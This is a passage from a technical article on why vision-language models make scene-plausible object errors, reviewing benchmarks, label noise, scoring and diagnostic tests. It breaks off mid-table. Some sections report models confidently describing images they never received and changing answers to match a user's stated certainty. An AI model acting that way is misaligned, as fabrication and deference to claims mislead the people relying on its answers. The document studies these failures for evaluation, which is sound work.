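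In *LEMoN*, Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024) come closer to comparing the two kinds of error. They tested methods for finding wrong captions in image collections, including COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. In each test, they replaced about 40% of the captions with captions from other photographs. In one version, the replacement could come from any photograph. In another, it came from a photograph with the same category of object, so it was more likely to suit the picture.

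The table shows the AUROC of three methods on COCO. AUROC here measures how well a method ranks wrong captions as more suspicious than correct ones.

| Method | Caption from any photograph | Caption from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 0.945 | 0.766 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| CapFilt | 0.999 | 0.993 |

Deep k-NN finds the photographs most similar to the one in question and checks whether their captions are of the same type as its caption. This is close to a check against context, because a caption passes if its type usually goes with such pictures. Deep k-NN's performance fell the most when the wrong captions came from photographs in the same category instead of from any photograph. CLIP similarity, which measures how well a caption matches the photograph as a whole, ranked a wrong caption above a correct one 0.5% of the time when replacements came from any photograph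 and 6.2% of the time when they came from the same category. CapFilt, which had learned to recognize bad captions by training on accurate ones from COCO itself, hardly got worse.

These results fit the argument, but they concern captions swapped by a program, which may differ from a model's own mistakes. A caption from the same category is also more likely to be true of its new photograph by accident. The researchers would then have counted it as an error, which would make every method look worse than it was. The gap was also much smaller for chest X-rays, where CLIP similarity scored 0.668 with reports from any patient and 0.641 with reports from patients with the same disease label. CLIP similarity was poor at judging X-ray reports in both cases, so its score had little room to fall.

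A few comparisons also involve claims about the same image. In their study of training, Pang and colleagues describe a photograph of a boy with a goose. Only five people judged each claim about it. All five rejected the claim that it showed a toy gun, but only two rejected the claim that the boy's pacifier was a blue candy. A toy gun would also suit a boy quite well, so the difference may have more to do with the pacifier's resemblance to candy than with what fits the scene.

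A direct test would pair each image with two wrong answers, one that suits the scene and one that doesn't. Both answers would resemble the real object equally, and the same reviewers would check them under the same conditions. None of these experiments does this, and possibly no published study does. The general claim therefore rests on this partial evidence and on the argument about what each kind of check can detect.

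### Are plausible errors better mistakes?

A low catch rate matters less if the errors that get through do little harm, and some researchers argue that labels close to the right one do less harm than labels far from it. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) object to the usual practice of treating all wrong labels as equally wrong. They give the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a lamppost for a tree is a small problem because neither will move, but mistaking a person for a tree is serious because the car has to predict what the person will do.

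One study measured the severity of mistakes using WordNet, which arranges words in a tree of categories. The severity was the height in the tree of the smallest category containing both the correct label and the predicted one. A terrier and a lamppost meet near the top, so confusing them counts as more severe than confusing two breeds of terrier, which meet low in the tree. Image classifiers had come to make far fewer mistakes over the years, but by this measure their remaining mistakes were about as severe as before.

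Classifiers are normally trained with all the credit for an image going to its correct label. One of the team's remedies, "soft labels", gives some of that credit to related labels, with closer relatives receiving more. On a set of 608 categories, a strong version reduced the average severity of mistakes from 6.97 to 6.62 but raised the error rate from 31.6% to 37.3%. A milder version did better on photographs of plants and animals, reducing average severity from 2.43 to 2.35 while the error rate stayed at 44.0%.

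The best argument for this approach is that every model will make some mistakes, so developers should try to make them mistakes that do little harm. If a user would act the same way on "lamppost" and "tree", it hardly matters whether a reviewer catches the error. A somewhat higher error rate could be acceptable if it meant fewer disasters.

Two labels can be close because their categories are related, as in WordNet, or because the things they name appear in the same scenes. Things in related categories often need the same response, while things that share a scene often need different ones. Trees, lampposts and people are all common at the roadside, so a check against context would accept the wrong label "tree" whether the object was a lamppost or a person.

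Suppose a waste-collection crew uses the model's answer to choose which vehicle to send for a refrigerator left on a pavement. If the model answers "freezer", the crew still sends the right vehicle, but if it answers "bicycle", the crew may send one that can't carry a refrigerator. Yet a reviewer who checks only whether the answer fits the scene is more likely to question "freezer", because freezers, unlike bicycles, are rare on pavements.

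Bertinetto and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about replacing one kind of closeness with another. When they randomly shuffled the categories in the tree and retrained, their methods were much worse at making mistakes that were close in the shuffled tree. They concluded that the relationship used to define a "better" mistake is crucial. They didn't test closeness of scene, so their work doesn't show that errors suited to the scene are less harmful.

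For some purposes, plausible errors may do less harm than random ones. A person who only wants to know whether something is blocking the pavement can act on "bicycle" as well as on "refrigerator". In the two-system example, 80% of plausible errors survive review, compared with 10% of random ones. If a surviving plausible error does less than one eighth of the harm of a surviving random one, System B is the better choice, even though 66 of its errors get through and only 24 of System A's do. Otherwise, System A is at least as good.

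## Building and scoring a test for plausible errors

A model can do well on an ordinary accuracy test by relying on the scene, so a test for plausible errors needs questions for which the scene suggests the wrong answer, plus ordinary questions for comparison. For yes/no questions about objects, the steps are:

1. Choose images like the ones the model will handle in use. A waste-collection crew should use its own photographs of pavements.
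2. For each image, choose an absent object that the scene suggests and a present object that it doesn't. In the street photograph these could be a bicycle and the refrigerator.
3. Add controls: an absent object unrelated to the scene, such as a giraffe, and a present object that belongs there, such as a car.
4. Run the questions without the images and remove those whose wording gives away the answer.
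5. Have people check every label against the image.
6. Score false affirmations and false denials separately, and compare each with its control.

The published tests each carry out some of these steps, and their results show what goes wrong when a test omits the others.

### POPE's three sets of questions

The best-known test is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who built ORIC. In POPE, a model answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about photographs from COCO, where annotators looked for 80 kinds of object in every picture.

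Each image gets *l* questions, half about present objects and half about absent ones, so there are *k* = *l*/2 absent objects. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) describes the version that most researchers use, which has 500 images with six questions each, so *k* is 3. Three rules for choosing the absent objects produce three sets of 3,000 questions.

| Set | Rule for choosing the *k* absent objects | Possible choice for the street photograph |
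|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw them at random from all objects absent from the image | Giraffe |
| Popular | Take the absent objects that appear most often in the whole collection | Person |
| Adversarial | Take the absent objects that most often appear alongside the objects in the image | Bicycle |

The rules came from an analysis of image descriptions by four early models. On average, 42% to 55% of the objects that a model wrongly mentioned were among the ten most common in COCO. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% were among the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables. If the errors had been spread evenly across the 80 kinds of object, any ten would have accounted for only an eighth of them.

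Later results show the same pattern. Neuhaus and Hein ran 17 open models on POPE in 2025. With the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered yes to 60 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects in the random set, 229 in the popular set and 361 in the adversarial set. Ovis2-8B made far fewer of these errors, but they also increased sixfold, from 22 in the random set to 132 in the adversarial set.

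POPE's three sets all use the same objects that are present in the images, and these aren't selected for how well they suit the scene. POPE can therefore show that models are more likely to report an absent object when it is plausible, but not that they deny a present object because it is out of place.

### How ORIC chooses its objects

ORIC, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, covers both errors. It has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO images. Half are about objects that are present but unexpected in the scene, and half are about objects that are expected but absent.

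To choose which present objects to ask about, a program measures how much of the picture each kind of object covers and splits the objects at the median. The larger ones serve as background, and the smaller ones are candidates for questions. GPT-5 then receives the names of the background objects, without the picture, and judges whether a candidate is likely to be there. For the street photograph, given "car, person, traffic light", it might answer "no" for a refrigerator. The program picks the objects to ask about at random from the candidates that received a "no".

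To choose the absent objects, the method uses CLIP, the model that compares images and texts. CLIP finds the photograph in the collection that looks most like the original, then scores how well a sentence such as "an image contains a bicycle" matches this second photograph. The absent objects with the highest scores become questions. The second photograph helps because a similar street may actually contain a bicycle. In one example from the paper, the method chose an oven, a microwave and a spoon.

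Li and colleagues checked 300 of the resulting questions by hand. They rejected six because the label was wrong or the object didn't conflict with the scene as intended. Of the remaining 294, they rated the conflict as strong in 169 and borderline in 125, so about two in five are weak examples of what the test is meant to measure.

The method may also be biased against GPT-5, which both selected the present objects and took the test. GPT-5 had rated every one of those objects unlikely from the text alone. The same questions may be easier for a model that makes different predictions.

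### Which error is more common

For the 50-question pilot, the researchers rewrote POPE questions by hand. The models' macro F1 fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60 on the same images. For "yes" answers, precision is the share that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that the model affirms. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

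With 50 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the exact score is uncertain, but the fall is too large to be explained by chance. The decline was smaller on the full benchmark, where a program chose the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest macro F1 at 79.55, down from 88.03 on POPE, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 78.61, down from 88.56. Emu3-Chat, another open model, fell from 86.66 to 64.78. Models with similar scores on POPE can therefore perform very differently when objects conflict with the scene.

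False denials were more common than false affirmations for eight of the 11 vision-language models in the paper's main results. The opposite was true for LLaVA-1.6, Janus-Pro-7B and EVE-7B. GPT-5 denied 29% of the present objects and affirmed about 13% of the absent ones. (A figure printed in the paper implies 11% for the absent objects, but GPT-5's overall recall and its share of "yes" answers both imply 13%.)

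These totals don't show how many errors the scene caused. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision denied every object in the test, expected or not, so its false denials are not evidence about the effect of context. Li and colleagues ran a separate, more informative control experiment in which they replaced one or both kinds of selected object with randomly chosen ones. The table gives the resulting error rates.

| Model | Denied, random present object | Denied, unexpected present object | Affirmed, random absent object | Affirmed, expected absent object |
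|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 28% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17% | 26% | 3% | 16% |
| InternVL3-9B | 19% | 31% | 2% | 18% |
| Emu3-Chat | 33% | 51% | 3% | 19% |

All four models made more false denials than false affirmations, but they also falsely denied many ordinary objects. The choice of object had a greater effect on false affirmations for GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, though not for Emu3. For GPT-5, choosing unexpected objects raised false denials by about 10 percentage points, and choosing expected ones raised false affirmations by about 12.

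The researchers also examined errors that persisted when they reworded the question in four ways. Expectations about the whole scene accounted for about half of these errors, but also for about half of the questions in their hand check. This is what one would see if all kinds of question were equally hard, so it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that these expectations cause the most trouble. Questions about the missing member of a set of objects that people use together made up 11% of the checked questions and 19% of the persistent errors, which hints that they are harder, but the numbers are small.

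### Are unexpected objects just harder to see?

Visual difficulty could still explain part of the drop in the pilot's scores. Li and colleagues argue that it can't, because the images stayed the same, but they changed the object in the question. For a photograph of a baseball field, for example, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle. Both objects are in the picture, but one may be smaller, blurrier or partly hidden.

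The full benchmark makes this problem worse by drawing its present objects from the smaller half. Small objects make up 45% of them, compared with 28% in POPE, and large objects make up 14%, compared with 37%. The paper reports how many present objects GPT-5 recognized in each size group:

| Object size | POPE | ORIC |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78% | 68% |
| Medium | 88% | 72% |
| Large | 94% | 84% |

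GPT-5's recall was about 88% in POPE and about 72% in ORIC, which has a greater share of small objects. If GPT-5 had recognized objects of each size as often in ORIC as it did in POPE, its recall in ORIC would have been about 85%. By this rough estimate, the mix of sizes accounts for about 3 of the 16 points lost. The same calculation for Qwen3-VL gives about 3 of 14.

Size explains only a small part of the drop, but other visual differences could still explain some of the rest. Objects in the "small" group may range from a few pixels wide to fairly distinct, and the groups don't account for blur or objects blocking one another.

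Size can't explain why a model reports an object that is absent, but the object may resemble something in the picture. In one pilot question, the researchers asked about a sheep in a rural scene that contained only a cow. A "yes" could come from an association between sheep and rural scenes, or from mistaking the cow for a sheep.

A tester can reduce both problems. Before including an object that is in the photograph, the tester can show it to people with its surroundings removed. If they can't name it, a model's failure to name it isn't evidence that the model relied on the scene. For questions about absent objects, a reviewer can mark those where something in the image looks similar to the object and score them separately.

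### Objects labelled absent that are really there

In a collection like COCO, "absent" usually means that no annotator marked the object. Annotators miss some objects, and the ones they miss are more likely to be things that belong in the scene. Suppose they overlook one object in 20. If 30% of street photographs contain a bicycle, then 1.5% of all street photographs contain an unmarked bicycle and 70% contain no bicycle. So about 2% of the photographs without a bicycle label contain one. For an object that appears in one street photograph in 1,000, the same calculation gives 0.005%.

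A rule that selects objects expected in an image but missing from its labels also selects objects the annotators overlooked. If a model correctly reports an unlabelled bicycle, the test scores the answer as a false affirmation.

Neuhaus and Hein measured the problem by relabelling all 500 POPE images. Two people had to agree on each decision, and they could mark a question as ambiguous.

| POPE questions | Original label wrong | Ambiguous |
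|---|---|---|
| Present objects (all sets) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Absent objects, random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Absent objects, popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Absent objects, adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

As expected, labels that marked an object as absent were least reliable in the popular and adversarial sets. The original annotators had missed people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in a salad. The ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

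If even a few percent of labels are wrong, they can account for a large share of a good model's apparent errors. In the adversarial set, 2.2% wrong labels means 33 questions. PaliGemma2-3B had only 64 false affirmations in that set, so if it detected all 33 of the mislabeled objects, about half of these were correct answers.

The labels for present objects were worse overall. Some marked a scooter as a motorcycle, or a separate mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Under the corrected labels, a "yes" to the laptop counts as a false affirmation. The corrections nearly doubled the number of false affirmations in the random set for most models. They also changed the ranking by average F1, with InternVL2.5-26B falling from first to tenth and InternVL2.5-78B rising from twelfth to second.

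ORIC takes its labels from the same collection, yet its hand check found problems in only three of 150 questions about present objects and three of 150 about absent ones. The 2% rate for absent objects is close to the 2.2% of labels that were wrong in POPE's adversarial set. Neuhaus and Hein found a much higher rate for present objects, 9.3%, and the sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. ORIC's check may have been more lenient because it had no separate category for ambiguous labels.

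Labeling errors could account for some of GPT-5's false affirmations, which occurred on 13% of questions, or about 134 of 1,000. If ORIC's absent objects had the same faults as POPE's adversarial set, about 22 would really be present and another 73 would be ambiguous. Some evidence suggests that bad labels don't explain most of the errors. When Li and colleagues had people answer 200 of the questions and used their answers as the labels, Qwen3-VL's macro F1 was 78.63, almost the same as on the full set, and its rate of false affirmations was slightly higher, at 19%. Still, anyone building a new test should have two people check every expected but absent object, and drop the questions on which they disagree.

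### Questions a model can answer without the image

If a model can answer a question from its wording, the result doesn't measure how well it uses the picture. The obvious check is to run the test without the images. *Mirage*, a study of models that describe images they never received, shows how often this problem matters and how easily the check can go wrong.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without supplying the images. On average, each model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time instead of pointing out that the image was missing. On six established benchmarks, four models kept about 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed.

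To find questions that a model can answer without the image, many test builders tell it that there is no image and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks with that instruction than when it received only the question, so this filter will miss some of those questions. Testers should leave out the image and otherwise send the question exactly as usual.

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which runs every model being compared without images and deletes any question that at least one model answers correctly. In a test with three models and three benchmarks, it removed about three quarters of the questions. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, 240 of 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

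That last figure is below the 20% that guessing among five options would give, probably because the filter removes questions that the models get right by relying on their expectations and keeps those that they get wrong that way. The remaining questions are good at exposing plausible errors, but a model's accuracy on them does not indicate its general accuracy. Asadi and colleagues say that scores after filtering are only for comparing the models involved.

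B-Clean also works poorly for yes/no questions, because a guess is right half the time. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 87.5% of the questions, and the filter would delete those questions. It would also tend to delete the controls, such as "Is there a giraffe?" for a street photograph, because their answers are the expected ones.

A gentler filter discards only the questions that several models all answer correctly without the picture. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for a test on images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, removing a question only if both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got it right. For yes/no tests, it is safer still to keep the controls and report accuracy without images for each type of question. It also helps if each object asked about is present in some pictures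 and absent from others, because a model then can't do well by learning, for example, that giraffes are always absent.

Comparing answers one at a time is less conclusive. *Mirage Probes* labels a response as mirage-like by comparing the answers the model gives with and without the image, and describes this label as a proxy. If both answers are "bicycle", the model may have ignored the image, or the image may show a bicycle.

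### Letting the model reject every option

Multiple-choice questions are closer than yes/no questions to asking a model to name what is in an image, but ordinary answer options always include the right answer, while a user's own question doesn't. The benchmark HumbleBench therefore adds "None of the above" to every question.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* from 4,500 images with detailed labels for objects and the relations between them. They instructed GPT-4-Turbo to write questions about objects, relations and attributes, with highly plausible wrong options. People then checked 41,843 questions, deleting 45% and correcting another 11%, which left 22,831. The number of deletions and corrections shows why testers should check automatically written questions before using them.

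All 19 models in the test were open and had between 3 and 12 billion parameters. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20%. GLM-4.1V-Thinking had the highest accuracy, 73.46%, followed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 72.20%. On questions about objects alone, these two scored 69.30% and 67.77%.

The researchers then removed the correct option from each question that had one, so that "None of the above" was always right. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell to 28.89% and GLM's to 0.06%. In one example from the paper, Qwen2.5-VL chose a sandwich for a loaf of bread on a table. A sandwich fits the setting and also looks like the loaf, so the test doesn't separate the effect of context from that of visual resemblance.

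Another version replaced every image with random noise, which again made "None of the above" the only correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL scored 90.53% on this version. It usually rejected all the options when there was nothing to see, but seldom did so when a real scene made some of them look reasonable. InternVL3-8B, which did well on the main test with 70.19%, scored only 37.75% with noise.

A model could score 100% on both altered tests by rejecting every option. Cambrian-8B had the lowest accuracy on the main test, 55.56%, but scored 60.68% when the correct option was missing, and the researchers single it out as the exception there. It may choose "None of the above" too readily. A tester should therefore mix questions that have a correct option with questions that don't, and report the two results separately.

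### Scoring each kind of error

Overall accuracy can't show whether a model's errors are plausible. The table gives invented results for three models on a test with 250 questions of each type.

| Errors by type of question | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present object that suits the scene | 35 | 5 | 66 |
| Present object that doesn't | 40 | 70 | 74 |
| Absent object unrelated to the scene | 35 | 5 | 3 |
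| Absent object that the scene suggests | 40 | 70 | 7 |
| Total errors | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Share of errors that suit the scene | 53% | 93% | 54% |

Model X is about equally bad at everything, so its main problem is recognizing objects. Model Y makes almost no mistakes unless the scene suggests the wrong answer. Model Z answers "no" too often, regardless of the scene. A review that only checks whether answers fit the scene would miss most of Model Y's errors, as in the earlier example of two systems with equal accuracy.

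Subtracting each model's denial rate for expected objects from its rate for unexpected ones measures the scene's effect more directly. Model Y denies 28% of the unexpected objects and 2% of the expected ones, a difference of 26 percentage points. The difference is 2 points for Model X and about 3 for Model Z. Without this control, Model Z would look worse than Model Y, with 74 false denials to Model Y's 70.

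The test must be large enough to support these comparisons. With 200 questions of one type, an error rate of 15% has a margin of about 5 points in either direction. If the 200 questions were split evenly among four types, each type would have 50 questions and a margin of about 10 points, which could hide a real difference.

A single score can also reward a model for always giving the same answer. In 2023, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to nearly every question in POPE's random set. Its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, but its F1 for "yes" was 66.7%. Macro F1 makes this problem easier to spot, since a model that always gives the same answer scores only about 33%.

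Mousi and colleagues take another approach, which scores true and false statements about the same image together. Each image has one true statement and two plausible false ones. For the refrigerator, the model would have to accept "The object against the wall is a refrigerator" and reject the same sentence with "bicycle" and with "bench". Their counterfactual hallucination rate, CFHR, covers only the images on which the model accepts the true statement. It is the share of those images on which the model also accepts at least one false statement:

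CFHR = (accuracy on the true statement − accuracy on all three statements) / accuracy on the true statement

With questions in Modern Standard Arabic, Gemma-3-27B accepted 93% of the true statements and had an F1 of 0.86. But its CFHR was 0.30, meaning it also accepted a false statement for 30% of the images it appeared to interpret correctly. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted the same share of true statements in English, with a CFHR of 0.10.

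A high CFHR doesn't establish that plausibility caused the errors, because all the false statements in this test are plausible. In dialectal Arabic, the model AIN accepted 97% of the true statements and about 62% of the false ones. The plausibility of the false statements may explain this, or AIN may accept most statements in that language. Adding one unrelated false statement per image would help distinguish between these explanations. A low CFHR can also mislead if the model rejects most statements, including true ones.

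Open answers need a different procedure, because a wrong name could be a substitution or refer to nothing in the image. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) separated these cases with follow-up questions. When a model's description left out an important object, the researchers asked whether there was an object in that location, which they identified by its surroundings, such as in the hands of the person next to the wall. If the model answered no, they counted a detection error. If it reported an object but misnamed it, they counted a recognition error, which corresponds to a substitution. They counted a described object as a hallucination only if it was absent from the image and wasn't a wrong name for something present.

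To find what share of the errors are plausible, a reviewer would also have to judge whether each wrong name suits the scene. Reviewers should rate a mixed list of correct and incorrect names without knowing which are wrong. Otherwise they may rate a name as less suitable because they know it is an error.

### Results for newer models

Most of the scores above come from models released by the end of 2025. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) tests several newer ones, though on missing parts of objects rather than missing whole objects. The researchers digitally removed an expected part, such as the engines of an aeroplane, from each of 118 photographs. They then asked the models whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible.

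| Model | Correct on original images | Correct after removal of the part |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% |

Pairing each altered image with its original is a strength of this test because it shows that the models could clearly recognize the parts. When the part was gone, GPT-5.2 still reported it 42% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 56% of the time. Claude chose "hard to see" more often than "clearly visible", which is at least a sign of uncertainty. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort made no meaningful difference.

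The expectation here comes mainly from the object, as with the altered animals and logos in the study by Vo and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also didn't ask about unrelated absent parts, so some errors could come from a general tendency to report things as visible. With 118 images, each score has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. The researchers describe the set as a way to probe the problem, not to rank models.

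Evidence from ordinary pictures is more reassuring. Murlidaran and Eckstein compared nine models from the past decade on 100 COCO images and 100 film scenes. They found that recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost no detection, recognition or hallucination errors. However, the prompt asked for a single sentence and told the models to leave out objects that didn't help to explain the scene, which gave them few chances to misname one. The researchers also didn't select images with out-of-place objects.

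Of these tests, *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, August 2026) covers the most recent models. It uses 904 real photographs whose appearance is misleading, such as a mug of milk that seems to be upside down because the milk looks like its base. This is a related but different problem, because the misleading cue is in the image itself. Averaged over neutral questions and ones with a misleading description, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 81% of true/false questions and 85% of open ones, Claude Opus 4.7 on 67% and 70%, and GPT-5.5 at its default setting on 51% and 50%. Another Gemini model drafted the questions and judged the open answers, which may have favoured Gemini.

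The study also shows why true/false scores can't replace scores on open questions. The small model Qwen3.5-2B answered 64% of the true/false questions correctly, where guessing gives about 50%, but only 41% of the open questions about the same photographs.

None of these tests covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which all appeared in September 2026. The newest models with published scores are GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL on ORIC, and small open models from 2025 on HumbleBench. Li and colleagues also list ORIC's reliance on COCO images and yes/no questions among its limits. Someone choosing a current model to name objects in photographs will therefore have to test it on their own images, using both open and yes/no questions.

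## Finding the cause of an error and choosing a remedy

A test score shows how often a model makes contextually plausible errors, but not why it made a particular one. If a model calls the refrigerator in the street a bicycle, the refrigerator may have been too small in the picture, the model may have relied more on the street setting than on the object's appearance, or the user's text may have suggested a bicycle. These causes need different remedies, and a user can often tell which one applies by changing one thing and asking again.

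### Three tests for one wrong answer

Suppose a waste-collection crew's system gives the model a photograph, the question "What is against the wall?" and a resident's note that reads "Old bike outside number 14". The model answers "bicycle", and a person who opens the photograph sees a refrigerator. That person should first repeat the original request a few times, because many models don't give the same answer every time. If the answer stays the same, three tests can narrow down the cause:

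1. Crop the photograph closely around the object and ask what the object is.
2. Go back to the full photograph, cover everything outside a rectangle around the object with plain grey, and ask again.
3. Go back to the original photograph, leave out the note, and ask a question that doesn't suggest an answer.

If the model identifies the object correctly in the crop, it can recognize that object, so its original error came from either too little detail in the full image or misleading surroundings. If the answer is still wrong, the model may not be able to recognize the object.

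A crop removes the street but also usually gives the model more detail, so the grey covering is a separate test. Many systems shrink large photographs before the model processes them. If a system shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a refrigerator that was 400 pixels wide shrinks to 100, but a crop can keep all 400. The grey covering removes the street without giving the model more detail of the refrigerator. It should leave a rectangle around the refrigerator uncovered, because following the refrigerator's outline would show the model a shape that might not have been visible in a dim photograph.

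The table shows how to interpret the answers.

| Close crop | Surroundings covered | Note left out | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | Bicycle | Bicycle | The object had too little detail in the full view |
| Refrigerator | Refrigerator | Bicycle | Something in the surroundings misled the model |
| Bicycle | Bicycle | Refrigerator | The note misled the model |
| Bicycle | Bicycle | Bicycle | The model can't recognize the object, or several causes are acting together |

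In the earlier Bayes example, only the street made "bicycle" the more probable answer for the dim photograph. A model that followed the formula would therefore give the correct answer once the grey covering hid the street.

If the model answers correctly when the surroundings are covered, it could also have been naming a real bicycle next to the refrigerator before. To check, the user can draw a box around the refrigerator in the full photograph and ask which object the box surrounds. If the model now answers correctly, its earlier answer probably referred to the bicycle.

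If no single change works, the user should combine them by asking a neutral question about the crop, without the note. If the model still answers "bicycle", it can't recognize the object in this photograph. A person should then look at the same crop. If the person can't identify the object either, the crew needs a better photograph. Otherwise, it needs a different model.

False affirmations need a different procedure, because there is no object to crop. If the model says the picture contains a bicycle when it doesn't, the user can ask where the bicycle is, crop that area and ask the model what it shows. If the area contains the refrigerator, the model probably mistook one object for the other. If it contains bare wall, the scene or the text is a more likely source of the error.

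These tests show which causes are more likely, but they don't prove any of them. For example, a model may change its answer just because a mostly grey photograph is an unusual input.

### DO-Bench

In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied two of these changes systematically, varying how closely the picture showed the object and what the user claimed about it. They used an image generator to make 124 indoor and outdoor scenes, each with an object that doesn't belong there, placed off-centre among other things. They also erased from each scene an object that did belong. Five people checked every image, edit and crop.

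Each scene provides ten yes/no questions, for a total of 1,240:

- Four concern the unexpected object in the full picture. One is neutral, and in the other three the user first says that they suspect, believe or are certain that the object isn't there.
- Four concern the erased object, with the same levels of certainty. The paper doesn't print these sentences, but they presumably claim that the object is there, since the researchers designed them to conflict with the image.
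- Two are neutral questions about the unexpected object in closer views. The "cluster" view keeps the things immediately around the object, and the "crop" view shows little else.

The researchers summarize the answers in two scores. PerceptionAbility measures how rarely a model denies the unexpected object in the closer views:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − ½ (% denied in cluster view + % denied in crop view)

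PriorRobust measures how well the model's answers hold up as the user's claims become more certain. For each kind of object, the researchers plot the error rate at the four levels and take the area under the line as a share of the largest possible area. If A is that share for the unexpected objects and B is the share for the erased ones, then:

PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − ½ (A + B))

| Model | Overall accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
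|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 37.74 | 67.90 | 21.78 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 33.47 | 78.29 | 13.98 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.55 | 89.11 | 8.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.66 | 87.50 | 84.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.22 | 88.71 | 81.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.53 | 92.74 | 91.45 |

The larger of the two LLaVA models was better at confirming objects in close-up but worse at resisting claims, and its overall accuracy was lower. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might mistakenly conclude that it had poorer vision.

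PerceptionAbility also gives a rough estimate of how many errors cropping can't fix. Even in the closer views, GPT-5.2 denied that an unexpected object was present in one case in eight, Claude Opus 4.6 in one in nine, Gemini 3 Flash in one in 14, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B in almost one in three.

The score has a serious weakness because it counts only denials of objects that are present as errors, so a model that always answers "yes" would get 100. InstructBLIP-7B, an older open model, scored higher than GPT-5.2 although it answered fewer than a third of all questions correctly. A fairer measure would also include close-ups of other objects, such as a crop of a refrigerator with the question "Is there a bicycle?"

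For most models, denials became less common as the view narrowed from the full picture to the cluster and then to the crop. Crop size mattered for some models. Changing the margin around the object to 20% lowered PerceptionAbility for Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 83.87 to 77.02, though for most models it changed much less. Anyone running the crop test should therefore try more than one size.

The scenes are artificial, so the results for erased objects might not apply to ordinary images. However, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between visible traces of editing and false affirmations in any of ten models, and they saw the same trends when they repeated the test on 50 real photographs.

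### Yielding to a claim

The user's sentences that Wang and colleagues call "contextual priors" express what the user believes, not what usually appears in such a scene. "I am certain there is no refrigerator" would push a model towards "no" whether the image showed a kitchen or a street. PriorRobust therefore mostly measures whether a model's answer shifts to match the user's claim.

In the area calculation, the neutral question has a weight of one sixth, and the three questions with claims share the other five sixths. A model that answered every neutral question correctly and agreed with every claim would have a PriorRobust of 16.7. LLaVA-v1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B scored below that. A model that always answered "yes", regardless of the picture or the claims, would score 50, so both models would have done better by ignoring the user.

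The neutral questions about the full picture measure scene errors better because they show how often a model denies an unexpected object or affirms an expected one when nobody has suggested an answer. Wang and colleagues plot these rates but don't list them. They also didn't ask about ordinary objects in the same scenes, so even the neutral rates combine the effect of the scene with the model's general difficulty in recognizing objects.

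The claims are still relevant to the resident's note. In tests of every combination of claim and view on four InternVL2.5 models, stronger claims led to more denials in all three views, and closer views led to fewer denials at every level of certainty. A user facing both misleading text and a small object therefore has to correct both, because cropping doesn't cancel the effect of the text and neutral wording doesn't make the object easier to see.

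### Matching the remedy to the failure

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of diagnosis for questions that require both visual recognition and knowledge. (This is not the Vo group that added legs to animals and stripes to logos.) In one example, a model shown a photograph of Mukden Palace in Shenyang, China, says it is in Beijing because it mistakes the palace for the Forbidden City. In another, a model recognizes a pale tussock moth but wrongly says that it comes from North America. Help with recognition would address the first error, and supplying the correct fact would address the second.

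The researchers arranged their tests as a tree, in which each answer determines the next question:

1. Does the model recognize what is in the picture? It must say yes to the correct name and no to three wrong names of the same general type.
2. If it doesn't, is poor image quality the reason?
3. If it does, does it answer the factual question correctly?
4. If it recognizes the thing but gives a wrong answer, does it answer correctly once the question includes the name?

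Each kind of failure has its own remedy, which GPT-5 carried out before the original model tried again.

| Failure | Remedy |
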